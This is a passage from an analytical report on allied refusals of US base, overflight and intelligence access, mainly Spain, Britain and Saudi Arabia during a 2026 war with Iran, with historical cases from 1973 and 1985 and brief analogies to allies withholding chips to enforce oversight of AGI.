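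More notice might have made the refusal harder to justify. DW reports that the war caught NATO allies unprepared and that some rejected last-second requests. Washington did not consult them beforehand, perhaps because asking many governments for help with a surprise attack could have warned Iran. But the need for surprise does not explain the late request to use Sigonella, which came a month into the war.

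### "Defensive" bombing from Britain

The joint-decision understanding of 1952 gives Britain a say over the use of American bases on its soil, and in 2026 it consented in stages. It refused to support the opening attack but offered "defensive" support within days. Cook reports that later in March it also let American forces use British bases against Iranian missile sites and other weapons threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz. American B-52 and B-1 bombers flew from Fairford, an air base in the west of England.

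Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, as the fighting intensified. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Burnham approves use of British bases for US operations in Iran*, which cites Bloomberg, he kept Starmer's policy and classed the American strikes as defensive, so that approving them did not amount to joining the war. His office made no official statement.

This was conditional consent, and the condition had loosened since the first days of the war. At first the strikes had to protect British bases and allies. By the end of March they could also target weapons inside Iran that threatened merchant ships. Both purposes can reasonably count as defence, but a launcher that can hit a merchant ship can usually hit a warship too, so destroying it also helps the United States fight the wider war. The condition limited the purpose of the strikes, but there was no announced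 limit on their number.

It may still have ruled out some targets, such as government buildings or factories with no link to shipping. Britain could only make sure of this if it saw the targets in advance and was willing to veto some. Allies who supplied an AI project on condition that it served "defensive" purposes would have a harder time, because the same model can help find software flaws either to fix them or to exploit them.

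Iran did not accept the British distinction. In March it attacked the British air base at Akrotiri, in Cyprus, with a drone and targeted Diego Garcia, the joint British and American base in the Indian Ocean. In July its Revolutionary Guards declared that any base used for attacks on Iranian territory was a legitimate target. British authorities later arrested six men over a suspected attack on Fairford, and Burnham said there were "strong indications" of an Iranian role. The men were released on bail.

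On 4 October the United States flew 12 B-1s home from Fairford. American officials told Turse they feared an attack with several drones. Trump confirmed there had been "some threats" and said that leaving the bombers there would have invited an attack. Britain had agreed to host the bombers and did not change its policy, but Iran drove them out, at least for a time.

### What the refusals cost the Americans

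According to The Aviationist, the United States considered basing bombers at Morón before Spain refused. From there they could have flown along the middle of the Mediterranean and avoided most countries' airspace. The bombers at Fairford seem to have used two routes, one over France and the other over the Atlantic, past Portugal and through the Strait of Gibraltar.

Measured on the map, flying from Fairford instead of Morón adds nearly 1,200 nautical miles each way by the Atlantic route, or about five hours per round trip at an ordinary cruising speed. The route over France adds only about 200 nautical miles each way, or about an hour per round trip. The Aviationist's estimate that using Fairford added "many hours" to each flight therefore fits only the Atlantic route. As in 1986, the effect of Spain's refusal depended heavily on whether aircraft could fly over France.

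France cannot have kept all aircraft involved in the war out of its airspace throughout March, although some reports said it had imposed a ban like Spain's. On 13 March the tracking service Flightradar24 showed a B-1 from Fairford heading south over France, and two of the aircraft leaving Rota also flew towards southern France. France may have refused particular flights or changed its policy during the month. Switzerland rejected some overflight requests, but this mattered less as long as aircraft could cross France, to its west.

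Losing Morón may also have hindered the bombers less than its location would imply. According to an Air Force budget document quoted in *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026), Morón's parking area cannot support any armed strategic bomber because other buildings are too close for safety. Commanders might have waived the rule in wartime, and Morón hosted B-52s during the Gulf War of 1991. But Fairford already had a munitions depot nearby and experience hosting bombers, so the Americans might have used it heavily even if Spain had agreed.

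The tankers were harder to do without. They refuel other aircraft crossing the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, and southern Spain is a convenient base for both routes. Moving them to Germany kept them in use but farther from the southern route. Portugal eased the problem by keeping Lajes, its base in the Azores, open to American flights in transit. In late March, tankers, electronic-warfare jets and radar planes passed through it. Portugal had also opened Lajes for the airlift to Israel in 1973, after being threatened, but this time it seems to have cooperated without a threat.

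After Spain closed its bases, the United States depended more on Britain to host its bombers and on Germany to host its tankers. This raised *w*, the cost of the best workaround, for anything those two might refuse next. Britain could have asked for a great deal in return for its consent, such as a say in the aims of the war, but publicly it asked only that the missions be defensive.

The United States had substitutes even for Britain's help, though they were burdensome. The B-2s flew round trips from Missouri. In July the United States and Israel discussed raising the number of American tankers at Ben-Gurion airport, near Tel Aviv, to 40, which would have meant cancelling 30 civilian flights a day.

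Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, called the refusals "shameful" in a speech at NATO headquarters on 18 June and told the allies that by denying predictable access they had put "America's sons and daughters" at risk, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The refusals likely added some danger, because longer flights tire crews and wear out aircraft, but there is little to connect that danger with the American deaths, which Turse attributes largely to drones and missiles that struck bases in the Middle East. A refusal could plausibly lead to deaths if it forced aircraft forward into missile range. Aircraft in the Gulf are much easier for Iran to hit than aircraft in Spain, and an Iranian attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia destroyed an E-3 radar plane and damaged several tankers. But most of the tracked aircraft that left Spain flew towards Germany or France,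 which are also far from Iran.

### What Trump threatened and what he did

On 3 March Trump called Spain "terrible" and threatened to cut off trade with it. He repeated the threat at the NATO summit in Ankara in July, telling his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in front of reporters, "Cut off all trade with Spain, please." On the flight home he said that Spain had been "very generous" and had agreed to pay more for defence. Spain said he had softened after learning how much it already contributed. Less than two weeks later he and Sánchez sat in the same box at the World Cup final.

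Trump had been angry about Spain's defence budget since 2025, when Spain rejected NATO's new spending target of 5 per cent of national income. The war gave him a second grievance, and in July he made a deal over the first and dropped his threat to ban Spanish trade. Spain may therefore have conceded something to calm him, but by his account the deal did not include the bases. The threat was also hard to carry out because the European Union makes trade policy for all its members, so a ban would have become a dispute with the whole bloc.

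Trump's threats to withdraw troops led to more action, but mainly against Germany rather than the allies that had refused. In April, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Iran's leaders had humiliated the United States in negotiations. Trump responded by announcing that about 5,000 soldiers would leave Germany, and the Pentagon also cancelled the deployment of a missile battalion there. When a Reuters reporter asked Trump in late April whether he might pull American forces out of Italy and Spain, he answered "probably", but by 1 December the Pentagon had announced no cuts in either country.

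*Misguided and Misunderstood* (Friedman and Graefrath, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon also cancelled the deployment of a brigade of about 4,000 soldiers to Poland, and that Trump immediately reversed the decision. Cook still lists the brigade among the units that did not deploy as planned. Poland had been asking for more American troops, and Germany had taken in tankers from Spain.

This makes retaliation a weaker deterrent to refusal. The expected retaliation *R* in the bargaining test should count only the punishment a host would avoid by consenting. Consenting offers little protection if a country that helps can lose 5,000 US troops because of its leader's remark, while a country that refuses loses none. An ally would then have more reason to flatter Trump or raise its defence budget than to open its bases.

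#### The review of American forces

Hegseth had planned to announce at NATO headquarters in June that the United States would make additional troop cuts in Europe, but he dropped the plan after Marco Rubio, the president's national security adviser, and other officials saw it, according to *Hegseth Prepared a Bombshell Plan to Cut Troops in Europe* (Kubota, Gramer and colleagues, 2026). Instead he announced a review of American forces in Europe, lasting up to six months, that would also examine whether the United States could count on access and overflight "when we need it".

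Stewart (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Pentagon's NATO review preparing troop options for Hegseth by November 6* that allies were worried the review would punish countries that had not supported the war. In August the Pentagon sent the allies a questionnaire. An American official who had seen it told Cook that the Pentagon was asking what conditions each government would set on access, basing and overflight.

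The question is sensible, because Washington could avoid being surprised by another refusal if it knew the conditions in advance. But governments knew that their answers might decide where American troops would go, which gave them a reason to promise generous access for a hypothetical war and reconsider when a real one came. Even a sincere answer could be wrong. Turkey's ministers misjudged their own parliament in 2003, although they knew which war they were discussing.

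Competition among allies to host American troops also helps Washington. Vytautas Leškevičius, a former Lithuanian ambassador to NATO, compared it to the *Hunger Games*, the novels in which contestants fight one another to survive. Estonia competed with Lithuania, and some countries on Russia's border offered to pay part of the hosting costs. Governments that bid against one another for American soldiers are unlikely to agree on a joint refusal. But bases in Poland and the Baltic states would be poor substitutes for Spain's Rota base in a Middle East war.

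In September the Pentagon was considering options to withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 of the roughly 80,000 American troops in Europe, according to an NBC report summarised in Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026). By mid-November allies expected a cut of only about 5,000, mostly in Germany, as Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said the cut would be smaller because the Pentagon looked favourably on higher European defence spending and because its leaders had realised how much they relied on forces in Europe to project power in the Middle East.

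Congress had also passed a law in 2025 that barred the Pentagon from cutting troop numbers below 76,000 without consulting allies and analysing the risks. Großwald pointed out that this limit applied only to money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. But the Democrats won the November elections and were about to take control of Congress, which controls military spending.

The review was still unpublished on 1 December, and the decision was Trump's to make. A cut of 5,000 troops would be about 6 per cent of the force.

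#### New parking for bombers at Morón

In late August the US military announced that it would seek a contractor to enlarge the aircraft parking area at Morón, adding space for nine B-52s, or three if they are loaded with weapons. The project also includes ten fuel pits and should cost between $25 million and $100 million. It is part of a construction programme of nearly $500 million, centred on Rota.

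Altman and Trevithick see the spending as a clear sign of how much the military and Congress value the Spanish bases. They also note that the planning began before the quarrel, so the project was not a response to Spain's behaviour. It is better evidence of restraint, because the Pentagon could easily have punished Spain by cancelling it and had not done so five months after the refusal. The work will take almost three years from the order to start, and when it is finished, Spain will still have a veto over any mission outside the 1988 agreement.

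The United States also had plenty to lose by leaving. Rota hosts a squadron of American destroyers and some of the largest stores of fuel and weapons in Europe. In April Albares said neither side was considering an American withdrawal. Spain had refused the use of its bases for one war but still allowed their ordinary use, so Washington would have given up something valuable by retaliating.

### Whether refusing was worth it

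European governments may have learned from these events that they could refuse American requests and bear the consequences. Spain rejected every request connected with the war and, nine months later, had lost neither its trade nor its American troops. Italy suffered even less. Refusing may also have kept Spain safer, because Iran had less reason to attack it than to attack Britain, which hosted bombers. This is hard to establish because the British base at Akrotiri is much closer to Iran than the Spanish base at Rota.

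The opposite reading is that the refusals changed little and weakened Europe's protection. The bombing went on without Spain's bases. Officials in eastern Europe, who regard American soldiers as the best deterrent against Russia, faced a review that the refusals had helped to provoke. Some leading Republicans feared that Hegseth's approach would embolden Moscow. If Spain's refusal does lead to a smaller American force, Lithuania or Poland may suffer more than Spain, which is a long way from Russia.

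Friedman and Graefrath doubt that Trump is serious about leaving Europe. They think he uses the threat of withdrawal to extract spending pledges, and that the cuts so far are punitive but marginal. They would prefer a real withdrawal of combat forces, because they think American security does not require them. Their account fits the outcome in Spain well, since Trump threatened the country over both the bases and the budget before settling for concessions on the budget.

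So far the evidence favours the first reading in that the countries that refused have suffered little for it. It favours the second in that their refusals did not stop or visibly shorten the war. The feared damage to Europe's protection has mostly not happened, though a harsher decision by Trump could still change that.

Spain's policy may not outlast its government. Conservative and far-right parties won the election of 29 November, and Trump welcomed the defeat of Sánchez, whom he called "a DISASTER". *Conservative and far-right parties win Spain’s national election, defeating Sánchez* (Naishadham and Wilson, 2026) connects the result with demands for tighter immigration rules, so the vote was not clearly a judgement on the bases. The conservative leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, was expected to take over in December or soon after. The 1988 agreement would let him authorise what Sánchez refused,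 unless he accepted Albares's argument about the Charter. A refusal meant to enforce oversight of AGI would have to last for years, so it would need a firmer basis than one cabinet's opinion.

The mild consequences of refusing are also weak evidence of how Washington would treat an ally whose refusal seriously hampered its operations. Trump could let the matter drop with Spain because Britain and Germany were still helping. If they had refused as well, the bombers would have had to fly from the United States or from bases within easier reach of Iran, and the tankers would have needed another base. Washington would then have had far more reason both to make concessions and to carry out its threats.

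## Saudi Arabia's refusal in May 2026 and its reversal

In May 2026 Saudi Arabia's refusal did seriously hamper Project Freedom, an American attempt to get merchant ships out of the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. Washington reacted much more harshly than it had to Spain.

Iran had closed the strait to most traffic early in the war. Its Revolutionary Guards opened a lane along the Iranian coast, charged tolls and attacked ships that crossed without permission, according to Fortune (2026). A ceasefire in April did not reopen the strait, and the US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. By early May more than 1,500 vessels and about 22,500 sailors were stuck in the Gulf, according to the Department of War's *'Project Freedom' Aims to Get Thousands of Commercial Ships Safely Through Strait*.

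Until then Saudi Arabia had helped the American campaign by letting aircraft fly from Prince Sultan Air Base, southeast of Riyadh, and letting aircraft from neighbouring countries cross its airspace.

### From the announcement to the pause

On 1 May General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), briefed the White House on ways to guide ships out, according to a Wall Street Journal account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Trump announced the mission on social media on 3 May. He called it a "humanitarian gesture" and warned Iran not to interfere. In *U.S. Military Supports Launch of Project Freedom in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), released the same day, CENTCOM promised destroyers, more than 100 aircraft and 15,000 personnel from the next morning.

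The White House later said that "regional allies were notified in advance". But according to The Jerusalem Post, a Middle Eastern diplomat told NBC News that Washington coordinated with Oman, whose waters the new shipping lane crossed, only after the announcement. Trump spoke to Qatar's leaders after the operation had begun. Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the Americans had not consulted the Saudis beforehand either. Both versions could be true if Washington notified some allies without asking for their consent.

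On Monday, 4 May, the car carrier *Alliance Fairfax* passed through the strait under American protection in about three hours. Iran responded with cruise missiles, drones and small boats. Cooper told reporters that his forces had defeated every attack on the ships they were protecting and that helicopters had sunk six boats, according to a CENTCOM transcript (2026). Iran also hit ships outside the operation and attacked the United Arab Emirates, where an oil facility at Fujairah caught fire. When a reporter asked about Fujairah, Cooper called it a matter for the Emirates and "not part of our Project Freedom operation".

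Saudi officials told the Americans that they could not use Prince Sultan or Saudi airspace for the mission, which surprised Central Command. Trump called Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's de facto ruler, the same day. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio also made calls. Kuwait withdrew its permission too.

On Tuesday Caine and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth were still promoting the operation at the Pentagon, where Hegseth said that hundreds more ships were lining up to leave. That evening the crown prince phoned Trump and urged him to stand down, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, and Trump announced a pause within hours. Some accounts date the pause to 6 May because it was already that day in the Gulf. Project Freedom had lasted about 36 hours, and only two ships are known to have got out.

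### Why Trump said he stopped

Trump gave a different reason for the pause. In the post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump pauses Project Freedom for ‘short period’*, he wrote that Pakistan, the mediator, "and other Countries" had requested it, and that there had been "Great Progress" towards an agreement with Iran. His explanation had some basis, since the two sides signed a memorandum in June.

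Two American officials told NBC that Trump had halted the mission because his call to the crown prince failed and he needed to regain access to Saudi airspace. Ynet's *Project Freedom halted after Saudi Arabia suspended US use*, citing the same NBC report, adds that the military was preparing to move several more ships when the order came. The Wall Street Journal reported the Saudi and Kuwaiti restrictions on 7 May, citing American and Saudi officials. The New York Times gave much the same account on 1 July.

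Both governments denied the reported ban. The White House called it "fake news", and Riyadh rejected NBC's account, according to The Times of Israel. The officials' version is still more convincing, because people on both sides gave it to several news organisations. That version also explains why the defense secretary was promoting an operation that the president cancelled the same day.

The two explanations overlap, however. The "other Countries" in Trump's post could have included Saudi Arabia, and Bloomberg's *U.S. Looks to Unblock Hormuz With Quiet Version of Project Freedom* (2026) reports that he later said he had dropped the plan because allies in the region asked him to. The refusal also can't explain why the mission did not publicly resume after Saudi Arabia restored access on 6 May, even though Pentagon officials said they could restart it that week. The talks may have mattered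 more by then, or the Iranian attacks may have shown that the mission was too dangerous for merchant crews.

### Why this refusal stopped the operation

Spain's refusal made some flights longer. Saudi Arabia's was harder to work around because Project Freedom needed aircraft over the strait at all times. Caine said the aircraft were in the air 24 hours a day.

A detour adds more flying time to a patrol than to a single bombing raid, because patrol aircraft must make it on every flight. Suppose a fighter can fly for 8 hours, with refuelling in the air, and then needs 8 hours on the ground. If the flight to the strait takes *t* hours each way, the fighter spends 8 − 2*t* hours there in every 16. Keeping one fighter constantly on patrol therefore takes 16 / (8 − 2*t*) aircraft. The table applies this formula to distances measured on the map, assuming a speed of 500 knots.

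| Base and route | One way, nautical miles | Hours each way | Hours on patrol | Aircraft needed to keep one on patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prince Sultan, direct | 500 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Jordan, across Saudi Arabia | 1,100 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Jordan, around the Arabian Peninsula | 2,800 | 5.6 | None | Not possible |

The flight hours are assumptions, but the pattern does not depend on them. Closing Prince Sultan would have made the patrols more expensive, and closing Saudi airspace as well made the American aircraft in Jordan almost useless for patrols. Those aircraft could have avoided Saudi Arabia by crossing Iraq and Kuwait, but Kuwait had also refused. An American official told NBC that on some routes there was effectively no alternative. Tankers and surveillance planes needed the same permissions as the fighters.

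The United States still had two aircraft carriers in the region, and there is no report that the Emirates closed Al Dhafra, which is about 150 nautical miles from the strait. The United States could probably have kept up air cover with fewer aircraft, but at more risk to a mission that was already short of protection. Bryan Clark, a former Pentagon official now at the Hudson Institute, told the Journal that the planners had hoped "to get by on the cheap", with fewer warships than the United States used to escort tankers in the 1980s.

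In the bargaining test, *w*, the cost of the best workaround, was therefore high, while *B*, the value of the operation to Washington, was fairly modest. Only two of more than 1,500 ships had left, and Trump also wanted an agreement with Iran. He had more to lose than Project Freedom, because a wider quarrel might have ended Saudi help with defending other US forces in the region.

The timing of the refusal kept *w* high. In 2003 Turkey negotiated for months while American planners prepared alternatives, but the Saudis refused when the aircraft were already committed. Trump contributed to this by not consulting them. If he had asked in April, they might have given the same answer, but Central Command could have moved aircraft or designed a mission that needed less Saudi help.

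#### What Riyadh wanted to avoid

Hosting American aircraft had already exposed Saudi Arabia to attack. The 27 March strike that destroyed the E-3 radar plane at Prince Sultan also injured several Americans, according to The New Arab's *Did Saudi Arabia force Trump to suspend 'Project Freedom'* (2026). Saudi officials feared that helping with the new mission would make the kingdom a target again and restart the war. A person briefed on the matter told the Financial Times that Riyadh considered the plan "unnecessarily escalatory and not well thought through", as quoted in NDTV's *How Saudi's Defiance Pushed Trump To Halt 'Project Freedom' In Hormuz*.

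The American response to the attacks on 4 May must have added to that fear. The Journal reported that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were alarmed that Washington was playing down the attacks. If the United States treated a fire in the Emirates as someone else's problem, it could treat an Iranian attack on Saudi Arabia the same way. Gulf sources quoted in i24NEWS's *Trump forced to halt ‘Project Freedom’* said the limits would stay until the United States gave the kingdom proper protection.

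### The threat over interceptors

By most accounts the restrictions lasted about two days. On the night of Wednesday, 6 May, Trump and the crown prince spoke again, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait restored access. The Journal reported this the next day.

On 1 July the Journal reported that the White House had threatened to delay deliveries of the interceptors Saudi Arabia needed to shoot down Iranian missiles and drones, according to Israel Hayom's summary of the report, *US weighs military pullback from Saudi Arabia* (2026). The Journal, which cited American and Arab officials, had not reported the threat in May. The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom* says the threat forced Riyadh to back down.

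It is unclear when the White House made the threat. If the threat caused the 6 May reversal, it must have come within about two days of the refusal. Israel Hayom says that Saudi Arabia "eventually" gave way, which suggests a longer dispute. If so, the access restored in May may have been partial, and the threat may have secured the rest later.

The reversal also has a less coercive explanation. Trump had already paused Project Freedom when the Saudis lifted their restrictions, so each side may have given the other what it wanted. But if the restored permission covered a restart of the mission, as Pentagon officials evidently believed, the Saudis conceded more than that exchange required, which a threat would explain.

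The threat was well suited to a country under missile attack. Saudi Arabia had refused so that Iran would fire fewer missiles at it, but with fewer interceptors, a larger share of those missiles would get through. As a hypothetical example, suppose Iran would fire 100 missiles if the kingdom helped and 50 if it refused. If Saudi defences let through 10 per cent, refusing reduces the hits from 10 to 5. But if refusing also causes a shortage of interceptors that raises the share to 30 per cent, the kingdom takes 15 hits, more than if it had helped. Washington could therefore cancel the benefit of a refusal without doing any damage itself.

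The threat was also easier to carry out than a ban on Spanish trade, because delaying a shipment takes little more than an order. Washington also had a use for any interceptors it kept back. *U.S.-Iran conflict enters new phase as Saudi Arabia helps hit proxies* (Amiri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July the fighting had reduced American stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors enough to worry American commanders. Being the largest buyer of American arms normally gives Saudi Arabia some influence. But its interceptors had to work with the launchers and radars it already owned, so it could hardly have changed supplier in the middle of a war.

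New Lines Magazine's *How Allies Learned To Say No to Trump* (8 May 2026) used the case to argue that allies could refuse Trump without immediate retribution if they did so privately, gave procedural reasons and avoided humiliating him. Italy's refusal at Sigonella supports this. But the interceptor threat did not become public for almost two months, so the article could not have taken it into account. Retaliation for a private refusal can also be private, which makes refusing look safer in the public record than it is.

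Allies who withheld chips or data centres to enforce oversight of AGI would face a similar problem if they relied on the United States for their defence. Withholding parts might take months to slow an AI project, while an ally at war could run short of interceptors within days. The ally would then have to give way before its own pressure had any effect. Allies that are at peace, or that make their own weapons, would be in a stronger position than Saudi Arabia was.

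### How the mission returned

*US said weighing pulling troops from Saudi Arabia* (Magid, 2026), a Times of Israel article based on the Journal's reporting, states that Project Freedom "resumed covertly" after Riyadh relented. American military statements and later reporting largely support this, although the military at first denied it.

On 26 May the Journal reported that the Navy had guided out a Greek supertanker carrying about two million barrels of oil and planned to help roughly a dozen more ships. Central Command replied the same day that it was "FALSE" that the Navy had resumed escorting or assisting merchant ships, the shipping news site gCaptain reported. On 1 June its spokesman softened the denial, saying that American forces were not escorting ships but "continue to communicate and coordinate" with them.

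The distinction is smaller than it sounds, because Project Freedom had not used escorts either. On 4 May Cooper confirmed to a reporter that his forces were protecting the whole lane rather than accompanying individual ships. By early June ships were turning off their transponders and keeping close to the Omani coast. Bloomberg reported that when suspected Iranian attack boats approached one of them, helicopters appeared and drove the boats away.

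The effort grew over the summer. By mid-August, 15 to 20 tankers were passing through the strait each night, and about 10 million barrels of oil a day were leaving the Gulf, roughly half the pre-war volume, according to Axios' *U.S. conducting stealth operation to transport oil through Hormuz* (2026). American officials credited a two-week bombing campaign that had left Iran's coastal radars mostly blind. US Air Force fighters protected the ships, and the task force in charge coordinated with Gulf governments. Air Force fighters fly from land, so at least one host in the region must have agreed to help, though the officials did not name it.

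The Saudi refusal stopped the operation for about three weeks. The quieter version that followed may have suited Riyadh better, since it challenged Iran less publicly, but there is no evidence that the Saudis asked for it or won a say in how the Americans ran it. A state that wanted lasting oversight of an AI project would need more than a temporary halt, because Washington could announce a pause and then continue less visibly.

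### Moving to more willing hosts

The Journal also reported in July that Washington was considering cutting its forces in Saudi Arabia and relying more on countries that had helped more during the war. In late June Rubio had visited the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain but not Riyadh. Saudi officials took this as a snub, though the administration denied it was one. Kuwait had also withdrawn its permission in May and still received a visit, so any punishment was uneven.

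The refusal was also short-lived. In mid-July Washington approved military sales to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, the two countries that had refused, according to The National's *State Department approves US military sales to Saudi Arabia and Kuwait* (2026). At the end of the month, after drone attacks on the kingdom, Saudi Arabia joined the United States in bombing Iranian-backed militias in Iraq, the first joint attack the two had publicly announced. By then the Saudis had less to gain from staying out, because Iran's allies were attacking them anyway. Their defence minister still told Trump that the kingdom wanted the war to calm down and negotiations to resume.

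The Pentagon was meanwhile reviewing its bases across the region. In August, the Washington Post's *Pentagon weighing smaller U.S. military presence in Gulf once Iran war ends* (2026) cited eight people familiar with the matter. The National's *Pentagon weighs changes to US 'force posture' in Middle East and Europe* (2026) emphasises how vulnerable the war had shown American troops in the region to be. Troops at bases in willing host countries were vulnerable too, so the refusal was probably not the main reason for the review. On 18 November, Iran's army said it had attacked American installations at Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, according to Reuters' *Iranian army says it targeted US installations at Kuwait’s Ali Al Salem* (2026). Two days later, Al-Majalla's *Could the US pull its forces from the Gulf?* (2026) still treated the future of the American presence as an open question.

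Withdrawing American forces from Saudi Arabia would punish the kingdom and put fewer Americans within Iran's reach, but the United States would still depend on Saudi consent because aircraft flying between Jordan and the Gulf would need to cross the country. Bases in the Emirates would make Saudi airspace less important for patrols over the strait, but would put more aircraft closer to Iran.

### Iraq's refusal in November

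Iraq refused next, at least publicly. According to a statement from his office, Prime Minister Ali al-Zaidi told Trump by telephone that nobody should use Iraqi territory as a base for attacks on neighbouring countries. Dunya News reported the statement on 6 November in *Iraq denies US access to its territory for potential strikes on Iran* (2026). The Iraqi foreign minister warned that the country was not prepared for war and that strikes on Iran could have devastating consequences for Iraq.

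The refusal does not seem to have changed the war, since the United States already had bases in Jordan and the Gulf. Iraqi airspace was probably more valuable to the Americans than Iraqi bases, because the direct route from Jordan to Iran crosses Iraq, but the reported statement did not mention overflight. Al-Zaidi may therefore have refused something the Americans did not need, mainly to persuade Iran that Iraq was staying out of the war.

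## Withholding intelligence, from 1973 to 2025

Allies also supply the United States with intelligence, and they can withhold it without closing a runway or announcing anything. In late 2025 Britain reportedly stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because American forces had begun blowing the boats up instead of intercepting them. The United States also cut off intelligence to Britain in 1973, New Zealand in 1985 and Ukraine in 2025.

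### What allies supply

Some of what allies provide depends on geography. Britain's overseas territories and the Dominions (self-governing countries such as Canada and Australia) helped collect foreign signals from the 1940s, according to the Belfer Center's *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage*. In the 1980s Australia hosted sites at Pine Gap, Nurrungar and North West Cape that provided communications and intelligence for American nuclear forces. In return it received special access to American intelligence, as the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* noted at the time.

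Other contributions depend on people. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) mentions allies' diplomatic experience in Iran and their relationships with the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Allied analysis can also matter. British intelligence helped Washington foresee Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security website.

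The closest intelligence-sharing arrangement is the Five Eyes, which links the United States with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Just Security's *The Quiet Rebalance in Transatlantic Intelligence* compares such arrangements to a network of pipes and valves. A service worried about how a partner will use its reports can limit who reads them, delay them or leave out a subject, while still sharing everything else.

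Byman (2025) calls the effects of failed intelligence sharing hard to measure, though he expects allies to notice threats later and to plan from different assessments. When Pakistan closed its roads, the US defense secretary could tell senators what the detour cost each month, but nobody can produce a similar figure for a warning that never arrived.

This makes intelligence a weak bargaining tool. Washington makes concessions to avoid *w*, the cost of the best workaround, so it needs a rough idea of what *w* is. But an ally cannot prove what a secret is worth without revealing it, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the sale of any information. Some Americans already rate allied intelligence low. The Washington Examiner's *Trashing the Five Eyes alliance would be very foolish* quotes Mark Dubowitz, who heads a Washington think tank, as seeing "diminishing value" in the other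 four members. An ally that quietly cuts its sharing may escape retaliation, but a cut that Washington doesn't notice puts no pressure on it.

### The quarrel between Washington and London in 1973

Britain joined the European Economic Community in January 1973, and Prime Minister Edward Heath insisted on consulting its members about transatlantic questions before he answered Washington. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, wanted a new Atlantic charter and resented this. According to *The Real Special Relationship*, a book review in Air Mail, he said in August that it was time to "shoot one across the bow" and ordered American agencies to stop cooperating with the British. Robb, a historian of Anglo-American relations, finds that Kissinger had both intelligence and nuclear cooperation cancelled to make the British government more forthcoming about his plans.

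Accounts differ on how much intelligence sharing stopped. The University of Warwick's *Transcript of Nixon phone call reveals depth of collapse* (2011) describes a real cut-off. But Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* reports that the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely ignored the order. Both could be partly right if formal exchanges stopped while officials who had worked together for years kept talking. Either way, the order did not make Heath more cooperative.

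The war that led to the airlift to Israel began two months later, and Washington badly needed pictures of the fighting. Its only operating reconnaissance satellite returned its images a day after the war began, according to The Space Review's *Crisis in space*. The Americans wanted to fly spy planes from British bases in England and Cyprus, but Heath imposed heavy restrictions, and the dispute lasted until the summer of 1974.

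The Warwick account presents Heath's restriction of the flights as retaliation for Kissinger's order. But Britain also kept its bases out of the airlift and was trying to avoid an Arab oil embargo, so Heath had reason to restrict the flights even without the order.

The refusal made the flights much longer. On The SR-71 Blackbird, a website about the American spy plane, a pilot recalls that Britain would not let the aircraft land in England after its missions. The Air Force instead planned round trips of 12,000 miles from upstate New York. The first, on 13 October, took just over 11 hours, needed six refuellings and brought back good pictures, according to the site's *SR-71 Middle East 'Giant Reach' Sorties*. The pilot says the tankers came from Spain, which had closed its bases to the airlift. Spain may have tolerated the spy flights because they were secret, or it may not have known what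 the tankers were for.

### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

David Lange's Labour Party won New Zealand's 1984 election on a promise to make the country free of nuclear weapons. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. It proposed a visit by the *Buchanan*, an old destroyer that could carry them, because American officials thought it might attract little attention. Lange had hoped for a less ambiguous ship, but the Americans would not offer one, according to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*. His government refused the visit on 4 February 1985.

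Within days the United States cut what NZHistory calls its "visible" intelligence and military ties with New Zealand. According to Time magazine, Lange said New Zealand had lost joint exercises, some intelligence sharing and American training for its officers. He said the cuts threatened the country's ability to monitor the South Pacific, which it also did for its allies. The United States later ended its security guarantee to New Zealand under ANZUS, the two countries' defence treaty with Australia, but left the treaty in place.

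This was among the harshest punishments Washington has imposed on an ally for refusing access, and it did not work. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says that many New Zealanders, perhaps most, had wanted to keep both the ban and the alliance. When Washington made them choose, the government kept the ban and made it law in June 1987. Moran's *The untold story behind New Zealand's ANZUS breakdown* records that the leader of the conservative opposition accepted it too, twenty years later. By then many New Zealanders were proud of having stood up to the United States.

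Washington may have cared more about the precedent than about access to one port. If it had told New Zealand what the *Buchanan* carried, other allies could have asked the same about every ship. New Zealand is still in the Five Eyes, so the intelligence ties were apparently either easier to repair than the security guarantee or never fully cut.

New Zealand's rule resembles a demand that allies might make of an AI developer. New Zealand could not inspect the ship, so it refused entry unless it could be satisfied that there were no nuclear weapons on board. This left it to the United States to disclose what the ship carried, and the United States chose to lose access to the port instead. But New Zealand did not need American agreement to get what it wanted, because keeping a ship out also keeps its weapons out. An ally that fears AGI cannot protect itself this way.

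### The boat strikes of 2025

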